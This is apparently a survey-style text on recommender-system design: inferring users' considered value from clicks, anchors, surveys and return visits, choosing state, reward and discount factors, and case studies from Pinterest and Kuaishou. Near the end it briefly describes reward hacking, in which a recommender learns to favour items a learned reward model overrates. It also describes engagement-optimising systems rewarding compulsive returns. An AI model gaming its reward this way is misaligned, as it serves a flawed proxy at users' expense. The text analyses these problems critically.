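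Slow returns can also have other causes. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users whose interest declines with extended use, so a long gap may reflect temporary fatigue rather than the quality of the last session. The users who remain are also a selected group. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) examines how the mix of users shifts as some leave for good and others arrive. If the users a feed serves worst leave first, data from the remaining visits will overstate its quality.

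The amount of data the method needs is a serious obstacle. Agarwal and colleagues tested it only on simulated visits that followed their own model. To study the effect of the fading rates, they used 1,024 batches of 1,000 visits for a single user, who would need about 280 years to make that many at ten a day. The estimated tastes were very inaccurate when the two effects faded at the same rate and became more accurate as the rates moved apart. They suggest pooling similar users as an option, which would reduce the time needed. But two people may watch the same things for different reasons, so pooling could mix users whom the method is supposed to separate.

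### "See less often" as an anchor

A designer can also start from one action whose meaning seems clear. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this with Twitter's recommended notifications, using three days of data from millions of users. They assumed that nobody presses "See less often" on a notification they value. They call this action an anchor because they use it to infer how every other action relates to value.

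If people never press the button on notifications they value, then among notifications that received some other response, such as a reply,

share pressed = press rate for unvalued notifications × share not valued.

Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on 0.4% of all the notifications they reply to. Then 0.4 ÷ 2 = 20% of the replies went to notifications they didn't value, and the other 80% went to ones they did.

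The calculation goes wrong if the first response changes how likely people are to press the button. On Twitter, people were more likely to press it after opening a notification, probably because they needed to see the tweet before judging it. Suppose they press it on 1.6% of all the notifications they click, and on 4% of the clicked notifications they don't value. The share not valued is then 1.6 ÷ 4 = 40%. A model that used the average rate for all unvalued notifications, clicked or not, of 2% would overestimate the share at 80%, which would wrongly imply that people don't value most of the notifications they click.

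Milli and colleagues made this mistake in an early version and corrected it. Before the correction, a click implied a 32% chance that the user valued the notification, and watching a video implied 25%, both below the model's starting assumption of 50%. After the correction, the figures were 65% and 77%. A reply implied 93%. A long session with a lot of activity in the app implied a 91% chance of value if the user had come in from the phone's home screen, but only 64% if they were already in the app when they clicked, which is a sensible difference.

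The researchers caught the error because the first results looked implausible. They could have missed an error that matched their expectations. The 93% for replies may be such an error, since the researchers mention that people sometimes reply in anger. They also compared notifications chosen by the algorithm with others sent at random to estimate how often people press the button, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones. They call this part of the method a rough heuristic. They suggest checking the results against surveys but do not report such a check.

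Anchors are better at identifying unwanted items than tempting ones. Someone absorbed in gossip clips at midnight will not ask for fewer of them, even if they regret watching them the next morning. Positive anchors can also mislead. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "favourite" button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation politely.

The method needs little data from each user because it combines everyone's, but this hides differences between people. Some users press "See less often" freely, while most rarely use such controls. If one user presses it on 10% of unwanted items and another on 0.1%, the second will seem to value almost everything. The system would then keep sending unwanted items to the people least likely to press the button.

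### Asking people, and when to ask

Surveys avoid much of this guesswork by collecting a judgement separate from the choice. If the two users in the first table rate both items the next day, the first should rate the clip higher and the second the lesson. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which models tempted users explicitly, makes some use of ratings. Surveys require the additional assumption that answers reflect people's considered judgement. Whether they do depends heavily on who answers, when, and what they are asked.

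People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Suppose users regret 30% of their views, and answer a survey after 2% of the views they are happy with but only 1% of those they regret. Regretted views would make up 18% of the answers. Collecting more answers would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 30%. A platform can detect part of this problem by offering a random group a small payment to answer and checking whether the answers change as more people respond.

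Users answer a survey question more reflectively the next morning than during the video, which is when Kuaishou asks. But by morning they may have forgotten most of what they watched, and may judge a whole evening by one memorable clip. A question about the whole evening is easier to answer but gives little information about any single video. Users also can't rate what they never saw, so a survey about a clip won't reveal that they would have preferred a lesson unless it asks what they would rather have done.

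Answers also vary for reasons unrelated to value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of questions altered how people assessed their own values. Some people give high ratings to everything, and others say they want documentaries because it sounds better. Comparing each person's ratings only with their other ratings removes the effect of uniformly high ratings, but the exaggerated interest in documentaries can remain, because someone who consistently overstates it gives answers that look reliable.

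Few users will answer enough questions for a personal estimate. At Kuaishou's rate of less than one answer per 10,000 views, someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer fewer than four questions a year. A model has to infer the rest from users who seem similar, usually based on their viewing history. Two users with the same history but different regrets would then receive the same prediction.

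### When the plan itself was mistaken

Choices made in advance are also flawed, because people are poor at predicting what they will want. Projection bias is the tendency to assume that future tastes will resemble present ones, as when someone shops while hungry and buys too much. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Probe*, cite a finding that health insurance sales rise by about 7.2% on days with severe air pollution.

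Projection bias can look just like present bias. Suppose a user's interest in documentaries is 8 on a Sunday afternoon and will be 2 on Thursday night, when the alternative is a comedy worth 4. If the user's prediction lies halfway between 8 and 2, they expect documentaries to be worth 5 on Thursday and save several for then. On Thursday, they watch the comedy. A system that treated the Sunday plan as the true preference would attribute the switch to temptation, although the user mispredicted their interest on Sunday and chose well on Thursday. This could explain some of the unwatched documentaries in Milkman and colleagues' study of DVD rentals.

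Li and Zhao try to estimate each person's projection bias from purchase records. In their setting, a shopper wants one video game and can buy it alone or in a discounted bundle with a second game they don't currently need, so they have to guess how likely they are to want the second game later. Their model, Probe, includes a personal parameter that distorts this guess upwards or downwards. Li and Zhao also assume that shoppers judge a price by comparing it with what they expected to pay. They report that Probe predicts purchases with a better balance between false alarms and missed purchases than earlier methods.

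The model needs repeated choices between single items and bundles from each shopper, and it has to estimate the expected price, which no record contains. It also doesn't account for shoppers discounting later rewards, so an impatient shopper who refuses to pay now for a later benefit could appear to underestimate their future interest. Someone who buys bundles because they enjoy a bargain could appear to overestimate it. The model could make either mistake and still predict purchases just as well, so a better test than predictive accuracy would be to check whether people with a high estimated bias leave the second game unplayed.

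On a feed, the equivalent is to record what users save for later, whether they open it, and how they feel about their choice the next day. If someone who planned to watch the documentary is glad they watched the comedy instead, the plan was probably mistaken, but if they wish they had kept to the plan, temptation is the better explanation.

### Which signals to trust first

Designers should rely first on choices users make in advance, especially binding limits, because present bias influences these choices least and users have something to lose by choosing carelessly. They should rely next on next-day judgements from a random sample of users, which cover people who never set limits and can reveal plans based on a passing mood. Both kinds of data are scarce, so designers should keep some of each out of training and use it to test the other signals.

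The "See less often" button comes third. Pressing it is good evidence that the user didn't want an item, but not pressing it is almost no evidence that they valued the item. The timing of return visits comes fourth, and for now it is useful only for comparing large groups of users, because an estimate for one person would take a lot of data.

Models of bias can then use the few answers available to estimate those of people who gave none, as long as the designer judges the models by how well they predict next-day answers they have not seen. A model that predicts clicks better but regret no better does not help. Clicks and watch time are the weakest evidence of value, though they remain the best guide to what a user will do next. For a user who has set no limits and answered no questions, the best estimate is close to the average for similar people, with a wide margin of error, and asking the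 user is the most useful thing the system can do.

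## Setting up the learning problem: state, reward and horizon

When a user has set no limits and answered no survey questions, the system has to recommend something to watch without knowing what kind of user they are. Its choice affects both what it learns about them and whether they come back. To model this as a Markov decision process, a designer has to decide what the state records, what the reward measures and how far ahead the system plans.

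### What belongs in the state

If the state leaves out something that changes how a user responds, the predictions will be wrong. Take two people with the same tastes who are about to see the same cooking video. One has just opened the app and the other has already watched forty cooking videos. A state that records only tastes leads to the same prediction for both.

*Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues, 2021) divides the state into what has happened in the current session, which recommendations are available, and a user profile that carries over between sessions. The session part needs to include recent items, the user's responses and some measure of fatigue. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026), simulated users start each session with a fixed allowance and leave when it runs out.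 Each action uses up some of the allowance, at a rate that depends on the action and on how interesting the page is. Users can also tire of novelty. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each user has a personal limit on unfamiliar content, and that designers miss it because extra novelty can harm some users while the overall figures stay steady.

Between sessions, the most useful addition to the state is the time since the last visit, because someone who left an hour ago may want something different from someone who has been away for a month. A designer who cares about lasting value also needs the time of day and any plan the user has made, such as a limit or a bedtime, because a clip that is harmless at seven in the evening can cut into the user's sleep at midnight.

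The state should also include the user's traits, such as present bias, habit weight and settled tastes, but nobody can observe these directly. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) studies a simulated health adviser with the same difficulty. The adviser knows each worker's initial health and trust, but not the worker's type or how their health will respond to advice.

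### Keeping a probability for each type of user

A partially observable Markov decision process replaces the unknown part of the state, here a user's hidden traits, with probabilities. The system holds a probability for each type of user and updates it after every response. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process for Recommender Systems* (2016) was an early proposal of this kind. In *Latent Bandits Revisited* (2020), the types can be clusters of people with similar tastes. A system can learn the clusters from old data and then only has to work out which one a new user belongs to.

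*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) adds churn, meaning that users leave when a recommendation disappoints them. In its main example, users are split evenly between two types, and the system knows how likely each type is to like each of two categories.

| Chance of a like | Enthusiasts | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Niche category | 0.95 | 0.10 |
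| Popular category | 0.79 | 0.81 |

A like earns the system 1 and the session continues. A dislike ends it. After a like, the system applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of a type = old probability × that type's chance of liking the item ÷ overall chance of a like

If a new user likes a niche item, the probability that they are an enthusiast rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90.

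If they like a popular item instead, it moves only to 0.49. An unknown user is much more likely to like the popular item (0.80 against 0.525), but the response reveals almost nothing about them.

A short-sighted policy therefore always shows popular items and averages 4.01 likes per session. The best policy shows niche items from the start and averages 9.55, because an enthusiast gives 19 likes before leaving. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the short-sighted policy can be worse than the best one by an arbitrarily large factor, and that when the types are distinct enough, the best policy eventually recommends only one category.

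Keinan and Ben-Porat call the average number of likes social welfare, but the policy that maximizes this average benefits enthusiasts for niche items at a large loss to other users. The other users' likes fall from 4.26 per session to 0.11, and nine in ten of them leave after one item. A designer who wanted every user to benefit would reject this policy. The losses depend on the assumption that any dislike ends the session, which Keinan and Ben-Porat acknowledge is unrealistic. If a user stayed after disliking one niche item, the probability that they were an enthusiast would fall to 0.05, and the system could switch to popular items.

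Users can also change over time. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020) distinguishes preferences, which last, from intents, which may change within a visit. If there is a 5% chance that a user switches type between visits, a 0.90 probability that the user is a given type should fall to about 0.86 by the next visit.

The types could instead differ in present bias, but the system would then need observations that tell them apart. Choices between the gossip clip and the language lesson would leave the probabilities at 0.5 each, because both users in that example choose alike. Suppose that 10% of unbiased users and 60% of biased users set a time limit in advance. Seeing a user set a limit would then raise the probability that the user is biased from 0.5 to 0.86.

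### The system's discount factor and the user's

Engineers choose γ as part of the objective, but they have to estimate β and δ, which describe how a particular user discounts future rewards and belong in the part of the model that predicts that user's responses.

In the bedtime case, the designer needs β to predict that a user with a β of 0.5 will watch the clip and one with a β of 0.75 will turn it down. But the designer should judge the outcome using a γ close to 1 for a one-night delay, which makes sleep better for both users. The system should then withhold the clip from the first user and can safely offer it to the second.

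If the designer copied the first user's β into the objective, the system would recommend the clip that the user had planned to resist. It would also plan a day ahead to show no clip and then show one at midnight, a reversal that a constant γ avoids.

Designers could make this mistake by fitting a discount factor to people's behaviour and reusing it as γ. The fitted factor may not even describe people well, because most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that they discount exponentially, as Skalse and Abate point out.

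### Why a long horizon favours compulsive items

Suppose a system can show one of two items on every visit. Item A pays 10 in engagement, and the user returns with probability 0.5. Item B pays 6, and the user returns with probability 0.9. Someone who doesn't return is gone for good. If r is the reward and p the chance of return, then

value = r + γp × value, which gives value = r ÷ (1 − γp).

A is worth more than B only when γ is below 0.67. Suppose an impatient user values each visit half as much as the one before it, so that γ is 0.5. A system that copied this user's discounting would choose A, while a system with a γ of 0.95 would choose B by a wide margin.

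Now add item C, which pays 8 and brings people back with probability 0.95 because they find it hard to stay away.

| | Reward per visit | Chance of return | Value at γ = 0 | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 13 | 19 |
| B | 6 | 0.9 | 6 | 11 | 41 |
| C | 8 | 0.95 | 8 | 15 | 82 |

C overtakes A once γ passes 0.36, and B no longer wins at any γ. C's lead grows with the horizon. Like any retention measure, the formula counts a compulsive return as a success, much as session length counts impulsive viewing in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. A system with a long horizon also gains more from making users more likely to return, including by changing what they want.

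Whether the system protects the user therefore depends on how the reward is defined. Suppose users, on reflection, value a visit at 3 with A, 6 with B and −1 with C, compared with what they would otherwise have done. At a γ of 0.95, the totals are about 6, 41 and −10, so the long horizon now counts heavily against C.

A long horizon also magnifies mistakes in the reward. Because people return to C so often, an error of 1 in its estimated value per visit changes its total by about 10, compared with 2 for A. If the system estimated C's value at 4.1 instead of −1, C would again rank first. A very high γ is therefore risky when estimates of lasting value are poor.

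Recent systems still mostly reward engagement. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) trains a music recommender with a γ of 0.9. A like gets a reward of 1, and listening gets up to 0.1, depending on how much of the track the person played. Tracks that people search for themselves are included in the state but get no reward, so the system at least isn't credited for choices it did not make.

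### When people who leave can come back

Users who leave often return. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, model this with a friction parameter, which lowers the chance that an absent user returns at the next step. They prove that the platform's problem is equivalent to one in which users never leave but the discount factor changes with their satisfaction. At maximum friction, no one who leaves returns, and the discount factor is γp, as in the example.

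Suppose instead that an absent user is half as likely as an active one to appear at the next step. At a γ of 0.95, their formula gives values of 75 for A, 100 for B and 146 for C. B was worth more than twice as much as A when departures were final, but is now worth only a third more than A, because the platform loses less by disappointing users who will probably return.

Calvano and colleagues also find that higher friction lowers a platform's revenue. But it can increase use, because a platform that cannot easily win people back has more reason to keep them satisfied. They mention that push notifications reduce friction. If their model is right, an app that can bring people back with a notification may have less incentive to give them a good visit. Their model can represent this conflict because it treats revenue and user experience as separate quantities. A single engagement score would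 hide it.

### Sessions and elapsed time

Many designers treat each session as a separate problem because short problems need less data, but this leaves out how recommendations affect later visits. Mazoure and colleagues illustrate this with a shop whose customers visit several times a month. A system that optimizes only for the current session recommends whatever meets the immediate need. It never shows customers the rest of the range, so they have no reason to come back for anything else.

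Their remedy is to keep the short session but add a bonus at the end, equal to the estimated future value of the user's state at that point. For example, a practical item might earn 1 now and leave the user in a state worth 3, while an unfamiliar one earns 0.4 and leaves the user in a state worth 4. The practical item wins without the bonus, but when the bonus is added with a γ of 0.9, it scores 3.7 and the unfamiliar item scores 4. The method did better than session-only learning in four test problems, including a simulated HIV treatment. But the bonus is estimated from data on how users behaved under the old system, and if it measures engagement, it will favour item C.

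The designer must also decide whether γ applies per visit or per unit of time. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a system, tested on YouTube, that discounts by elapsed time. With a γ of 0.95 per day, if a user's next visit comes a week later, its reward is weighted at 70%, whereas discounting per visit would weight it at 95%. Elapsed time is the more natural measure, but when the reward is engagement, the system gains most from items that bring people back within hours, because twenty visits in one day go almost undiscounted.

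### Recommending several items at once

Most apps show a slate, meaning a set of items from which the user picks. There are more than 60 billion billion ways to arrange 10 items chosen from 100, so a system cannot learn a value for each slate. Ie and colleagues get round this with two assumptions. The user picks at most one item from the slate, and what happens next depends only on the item picked. The value of a slate is then

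Σ (chance of picking the item × long-term value of the item),

and the system only needs to learn values for single items.

Under the formula, a tempting item can make a slate worse. Suppose a slate contains only item B, and the user is equally likely to pick it or nothing. Counting "nothing" as 0, the slate is worth half of B's 41, or about 21. If item A, which has three times B's immediate appeal, is added, the user picks A 60% of the time, B 20% and nothing 20%. The slate's value then falls slightly, to about 20, when measured by engagement, and to 12 when measured by the users' considered valuations. Leaving A out is better than placing it below B, unless the lower position greatly reduces A's appeal.

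In a three-week live test, users of the YouTube system spent significantly more time engaged per session than users of a version that ranked by immediate engagement. The test did not show whether they gained lasting value. The assumption that only the chosen item affects what happens next is also weakest for tempting content. Ie and colleagues accept that an item may arouse curiosity even if the user only sees it, and a tempting thumbnail could keep someone scrolling even if they don't click on it. The user's available time also matters, and *Time-Constrained Recommendations* (2025) builds slates for users with limited time.

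### Horizons that differ between people

A platform could give each user a different discount factor γ, and a user might want to change it over time. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) discusses a diabetes patient who wants tight control of blood sugar before an important event and a more cautious approach at other times. Its method would let the patient change γ without retraining the system. Similarly, someone using a feed might want easy entertainment on a Friday night and help with a language course during the week.

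Each user's discount factor γ should be based on what they say they want, ideally in advance. If the system inferred γ from clicks, it would give the shortest horizons to the people with the strongest impulses. A simple slider from "now" to "later" could confuse people. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which one action is best at very low and very high values of γ, and another is best in between. Users would find it easier to choose between sample feeds than between numbers.

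### What a long horizon costs in data

Each extra step in the horizon adds noise from everything else that happens in a user's life. If the noise is independent and equally large at every step, the variance of the total discounted reward is 1 ÷ (1 − γ²) times that of a single step, or about 5 times for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and about 50 times for 0.99. A platform then needs proportionally more data to detect an effect of the same size.

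The effect of one recommendation is also usually small. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, estimate that a recommender's influence on users can build up over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. They model a choice between "chocolate", which gets more engagement now but slowly lowers a user's hidden satisfaction, and "kale", which does the opposite. When they added noise to the satisfaction readings, the estimated values of the two became almost indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction. They suggest committing to one kind of item for several steps, so that the difference has time to add up. But even with perfect information, the policy that maximizes engagement in their model gives dissatisfied users kale to raise their satisfaction, then gives them chocolate once they are satisfied.

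Training with a lower γ than the one the designer cares about can reduce noise. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a bound by Jiang and colleagues on the resulting loss. One part of the bound measures short-sightedness and shrinks as the training γ rises. The other measures estimation error, which grows with 1 ÷ (1 − training γ)² and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Raising the training γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the error factor by 100, so offsetting the increase would take at least 10,000 times as much data. The bound describes a worst case, but experiments showed the same pattern: intermediate values worked best, and the best value rose as data accumulated.

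However, a lower training γ can change what the system recommends. In the example with A and B, an engineer who reduced γ from 0.95 to 0.6 to get steadier estimates would also switch users from B to A. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove that, for several standard learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to keeping it high and penalising large value estimates. In small grid worlds with little data, a standard penalty on the model's parameters improved the estimates about as much as a lower γ. The results for larger neural networks were more mixed, but a designer can at least try the penalty before shortening the horizon.

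Learning from old logs adds another source of variance. The logs record what happened under the previous policy, so engineers weight each session by how likely the new policy is to make the same choices, relative to the old one. A session's weight is the product of the ratios for its individual choices. If the new policy is twice as likely to make each of ten recorded choices, that session counts 1,024 times, and a few sessions can dominate the training.

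Matveev and colleagues limit this by multiplying over only some of the steps and capping the resulting weight. Their main estimate of reward per session was 0.625 with one step, 0.631 with ten and 0.630 with fifteen, so going beyond ten brought no gain. Raising the cap from 0.5 to 10 reduced the share of logged tracks that the system ranked in its top 100 from 31% to 28%. These are small differences in offline estimates, and they have not yet tested the system on live users. Their horizon is also a single listening session, whereas retention takes days or weeks to observe. Because of this delay, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which describes work at Pinterest, replaces retention in training with signals from the user's next few interactions.

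## Learning from outcomes that arrive days or weeks later

Suppose someone watches sixty recommended videos on Monday evening and opens the app again on Thursday. A system trained on retention gets one piece of evidence about all sixty recommendations, three days later. The person may have returned because of one video, several videos together, or a message from a friend.

Delayed outcomes such as return visits are sparse, because a visit contains many recommendations but leads to at most one return. They are also noisy, because much of what decides whether someone comes back happens outside the app. If a good video raises the chance of a return from 60% to 61%, it changes the outcome for about one viewer in a hundred. A return also depends on everything the person saw, so the system has to work out how much each recommendation contributed. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

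Old logs make credit assignment harder because the previous system chose what to show to whom. If it showed cookery videos mainly to loyal users, many return visits will follow cookery videos even if the videos had no effect.

Early work focused on assigning credit for the late outcome to the steps before it. Platforms that publish live results now mostly use a proxy instead, a signal that arrives sooner and tends to correlate with the late outcome.

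### Passing credit back

For example, a user might watch a plain introductory video, then a better one, and then make a return visit worth 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, only the better video gains value the first time the system learns from this sequence, because the return came straight after it. The next time, the introductory video gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it led to the better video, which now has a value of 10.

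Errors travel back in the same way, because the system trains each estimate on another estimate. If it overestimates the value of an item that users rarely saw, old logs contain little data to correct the mistake. When Zou and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on JD.com's logs, the performance of both peaked after about 40 rounds and then fell rapidly. Their own system, FeedRec, adds a second network that simulates users. For each recommendation, it predicts the user's response, the time spent, whether the user leaves and how long they stay away. The recommender trains on these simulated visits as well as on the logs, and its performance stayed stable.

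In estimates from logged data, rewarding quick returns also produced more clicks than rewarding clicks did. A version trained only on return time got 3.7 clicks per session, one trained only on clicks got 2.6, and one trained on clicks, scrolling depth and return time together got 4.0. These estimates were not checked in a live test, and some look unreliable. For example, one competing method has an estimated average return time of 18.3 days, although the longest gap in the data was 17 days.

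Mazoure and colleagues, whose method adds a bonus for future value at the end of each session, break down what a shop earns in a month as

reward per recommendation × recommendations per session × sessions per month.

In an invented example, a policy that earns a reward of 0.5 per recommendation, with 10 recommendations per session over 8 sessions, earns 40 in total. A policy that earns only 0.4 per recommendation but encourages users to return for 12 sessions earns 48. A system that learns from each session separately would prefer the first policy because it doesn't account for the number of sessions, which the bonus adds back.

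In a simulated shop, their method averaged 0.33 on the long-term measure when trained on that measure and 0.02 when trained on clicks. A short-sighted learner did no better when trained on the long-term measure (−0.02) than on clicks (0.11), although the results varied a lot between runs. They also built a simulation from the records of 10,000 users of a live service, with the likelihood of renewing a subscription as the reward. Of the four methods they tested there, only theirs beat the existing policy.

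*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* describes a similar effort for podcasts at a large audio streaming service. It models each user's recurring relationship with the recommender and targets outcomes that take weeks or months to appear. It reports substantial gains over systems that optimise short-term proxies, so a platform that can wait for those outcomes may do better without such proxies.

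### Learning a reward from pairs of histories

It is hard to say how much one video contributed to a user's loyalty, but easy to see which of two users became more active. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, use such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that estimates a reward for each recommendation. The model adds up its estimates over each history and turns the totals into a prediction:

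chance that history B wins = e^(total for B) ÷ (e^(total for A) + e^(total for B))

If B's total is 2 higher than A's, the model gives B an 88% chance of winning. Training adjusts the estimates until the predictions match the recorded verdicts. The recommender then learns from the estimated rewards, which arrive at every step.

One comparison cannot show which recommendation was responsible for the outcome, because the formula uses only totals. A history's total of 3 might come entirely from the first video or entirely from the last. The model has to learn each video's contribution from many other histories that contain similar videos.

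In their experiments, Xue and colleagues used a script to choose between histories, although they describe the method as learning from human preferences. The script compared 20,000 pairs of histories from a short-video platform, each 100 recommendations long. It gave 2 points to a session twice as long as that user's average and 0 to one shorter than average, then marked the history with more points as preferred. It scored visit frequency the same way. In estimates from recorded histories, the resulting policy scored 1.77 for visit frequency, compared with 1.14 for the best competing method, and 0.42 for session length, compared with 0.35.

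The script measures each person against their own average, so a light user who becomes slightly more active can count as much as a heavy user. But someone whose viewing grows from twenty minutes a night to three hours would score well whether they were delighted or unable to stop.

### One viewer and one author

A user may come across the same author only once every few weeks. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats each user-author pair at Kuaishou as a separate decision process, in which the next step occurs when the user next comes across the author. The state describes the user, the author, their past interactions and the time since the last one. The action is a weight that moves the author's items up or down in the ranking.

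Kuaishou cannot store the full history of every pair, and it could find a pair's previous meeting in its logs only 47% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict a pair's state at its next meeting. The system can then learn from a first meeting immediately, even if the pair never meets again.

The most valuable outcomes are also rare. About 3% of the examples contain a click, 1% a proper view, 0.2% a follow and 0.01% a virtual gift, which viewers buy for a livestreamer. The system learns a long-term value for each outcome from a shared description of the pair, so that the many clicks help it learn about the few gifts.

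This work follows a Kuaishou system, published by Qingpeng Cai and colleagues in 2023, which optimises retention by adjusting how much each predicted response counts in the ranking. Because return visits are rare and delayed, the 2023 system also uses hand-designed rewards. In a simulator built by Li and colleagues, a session lasted 2.0 requests with ordinary ranking, 6.7 with the 2023 system and 12.9 with the user-author model.

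In simulation, the method produced more than six times the watch time of ordinary ranking, but live on Kuaishou's short-video feed in late 2024, it raised watch time by only 0.131%. Daily use of the app rose by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Li and colleagues report that these gains were statistically significant.

When Li and colleagues optimised Kwai's livestream feed for follows and gifts, revenue rose by 38.6% (95% confidence interval 13.4% to 60.3%), but the number of weekly gift-givers rose by only 5.4% (0.1% to 8.7%). If the revenue came mostly from gifts, the average giver spent roughly a third more. They count this as a gain for the platform and also report 8.3% more new followers for livestream authors. They did not ask whether the givers were glad to have spent the money, which matters if some of them give on impulse.

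### How Pinterest chose its proxies

Pinterest, where people browse and save images, screened hundreds of possible proxies for later visits before using any in its rankings. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Pinterest's engineers wanted signals that appear during or soon after a session, correlate with later visits, and help predict those visits even when other signals are known.

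The engineers began with people who had been active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before a given day. About 4% of them became active on at least three days in each of the two weeks after it. The engineers trained a model on hundreds of thousands of examples to predict this change from what a person did on that day. Given one person who became active and one who did not, the model picks the one who did 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

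Which behaviors looked like good proxies for later activity depended on how the engineers counted them. People who clicked more were more active later when the engineers used total clicks, but less active when they divided clicks by the number of pins seen and compared the result with the person's usual rate. Someone who looks at ten times as many pins as usual will probably click on more of them, even if each one interests them less. The correlation reversed in the same way for light browsing across many topics. Saves, deeper exploration of varied topics, and moving from one pin to related ones were good signs under both methods.

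The engineers then linked these actions to retention in two steps. People who had just opened and saved a pin on the home feed viewed another 7.8 screens on average, compared with 4.5 from the home feed in general. People returned about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones.

Pinterest's engineers acknowledge that none of these links establishes cause and effect. Someone planning a new kitchen will save more pins, stay longer and return sooner however Pinterest ranks its pins. The screening also covered only people who rarely used Pinterest, whereas the resulting rewards apply to everyone. The screening can therefore only identify candidates, and a live experiment is needed to show whether rewarding one of them brings people back.

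### What happened when Pinterest used them

The main reward credits a pin with what the user does later in the same session:

reward = Σ γ^(i−1) × value of the i-th later action

Saves, downloads and screenshots count toward a pin's reward, but opening another pin does not. If a save is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.8, a pin followed by a save at the next step and another at the fourth has a reward of 1 + 0.8³, or about 1.51. The ranking model learns to predict this reward, and the prediction is added to the weighted score. Engineers set the weights so that immediate engagement stays level while the retention measures improve.

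A second reward favours new interests. A pin qualifies if the user engages with it and it is unlike everything in the groups of pins that represent their past interests. These examples count double in training.

Pinterest also penalizes pins that people open and quickly abandon. It first set the cut-off at one second for everyone. Overall results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period engagement and retention declined among "non-core" users, one of the groups Pinterest defines by patterns of use such as daily or monthly visits. The chance of a further action rises sharply after about one second of viewing for core users, but after about half a second for non-core users. The one-second cut-off had therefore penalized some pins that non-core users were interested in.

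Pinterest then set the cut-off at half a second for non-core users and kept one second for core users. In a month-long test, the trends in daily and weekly use were positive for both groups, and people hid and reported fewer pins. The table gives the home-feed results for all three rewards. A successful session contains at least one action such as saving, searching or opening a pin.

| Reward added | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, non-core users | Time spent, core users | Time spent, non-core users |
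|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later saves, downloads and screenshots | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned pins | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

Successful sessions only weakly confirm the proxies, because they are defined by some of the same actions that the system rewards. The number of weekly users is better evidence. It rose by 0.1% with the reward for later actions and by 0.11% when Pinterest added such a reward to its notifications. The penalty also made core users spend 0.46% more time on Pinterest, but that alone does not show that they benefited.

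### Viewing time compared with the user's own past

Kuaishou's OneRec uses one large model to generate recommendations directly, instead of the usual sequence of selecting candidates and then ranking them. The first version learned partly from a reward model that combined several objectives into a score. A recommender trained this way could learn to recommend videos that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking. Kuaishou also had only enough computing power to generate and score practice recommendations for 1% of users.

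The second version learns from how long people actually watch. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), by Kuaishou's OneRec team, explains that viewing time is the most plentiful signal and is closely correlated with time in the app and seven-day retention. Raw viewing time would favour long videos, so the system compares each view with the same user's past views of videos of similar length:

score = share of those past views that lasted no longer than this one

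Suppose two people each watch 40 seconds of a one-minute video. The first usually leaves such videos within 20 seconds, so that person's score might be 0.95. The second usually watches to the end, so theirs might be 0.2. The system counts the top quarter of scores in each training batch as successes (+1) and videos that users explicitly disliked as failures (−1), and it ignores the rest.

Results depended heavily on which system's recommendations the model learned from. When it learned only from responses to the older recommender, watch time on the main app rose by 1.05% compared with the first version of OneRec, but people watched 0.9% fewer videos and wrote 5.0% fewer comments. When the team added responses to OneRec's own recommendations, which the older recommender's logs lacked, watch time rose by 0.65%, videos watched by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%.

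The choice of reward also mattered. In a separate comparison, using the reward model increased comments by 15.5% and time in the app by 0.27%, while using the viewing-time reward increased comments by 0.9% and time in the app by 0.30%. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* presents real feedback as a way to avoid reward hacking. Real feedback prevents the recommender from exploiting a faulty reward model, but the recommender can still learn to pick videos that hold people's attention without being worth their time.

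In the main one-week test, time in the app rose by 0.47% on Kuaishou and 0.74% on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. Seven-day retention rose by 0.069% and 0.034%. The new model handled only some of the test group's requests, so the team also ran a test in which it handled all of them. In that second test, likes rose by 15% and 13%, and comments by 29% and 17%, but views of "cold-start" videos, which are too new to have much viewing history, fell by 44.7% and 36.7%.

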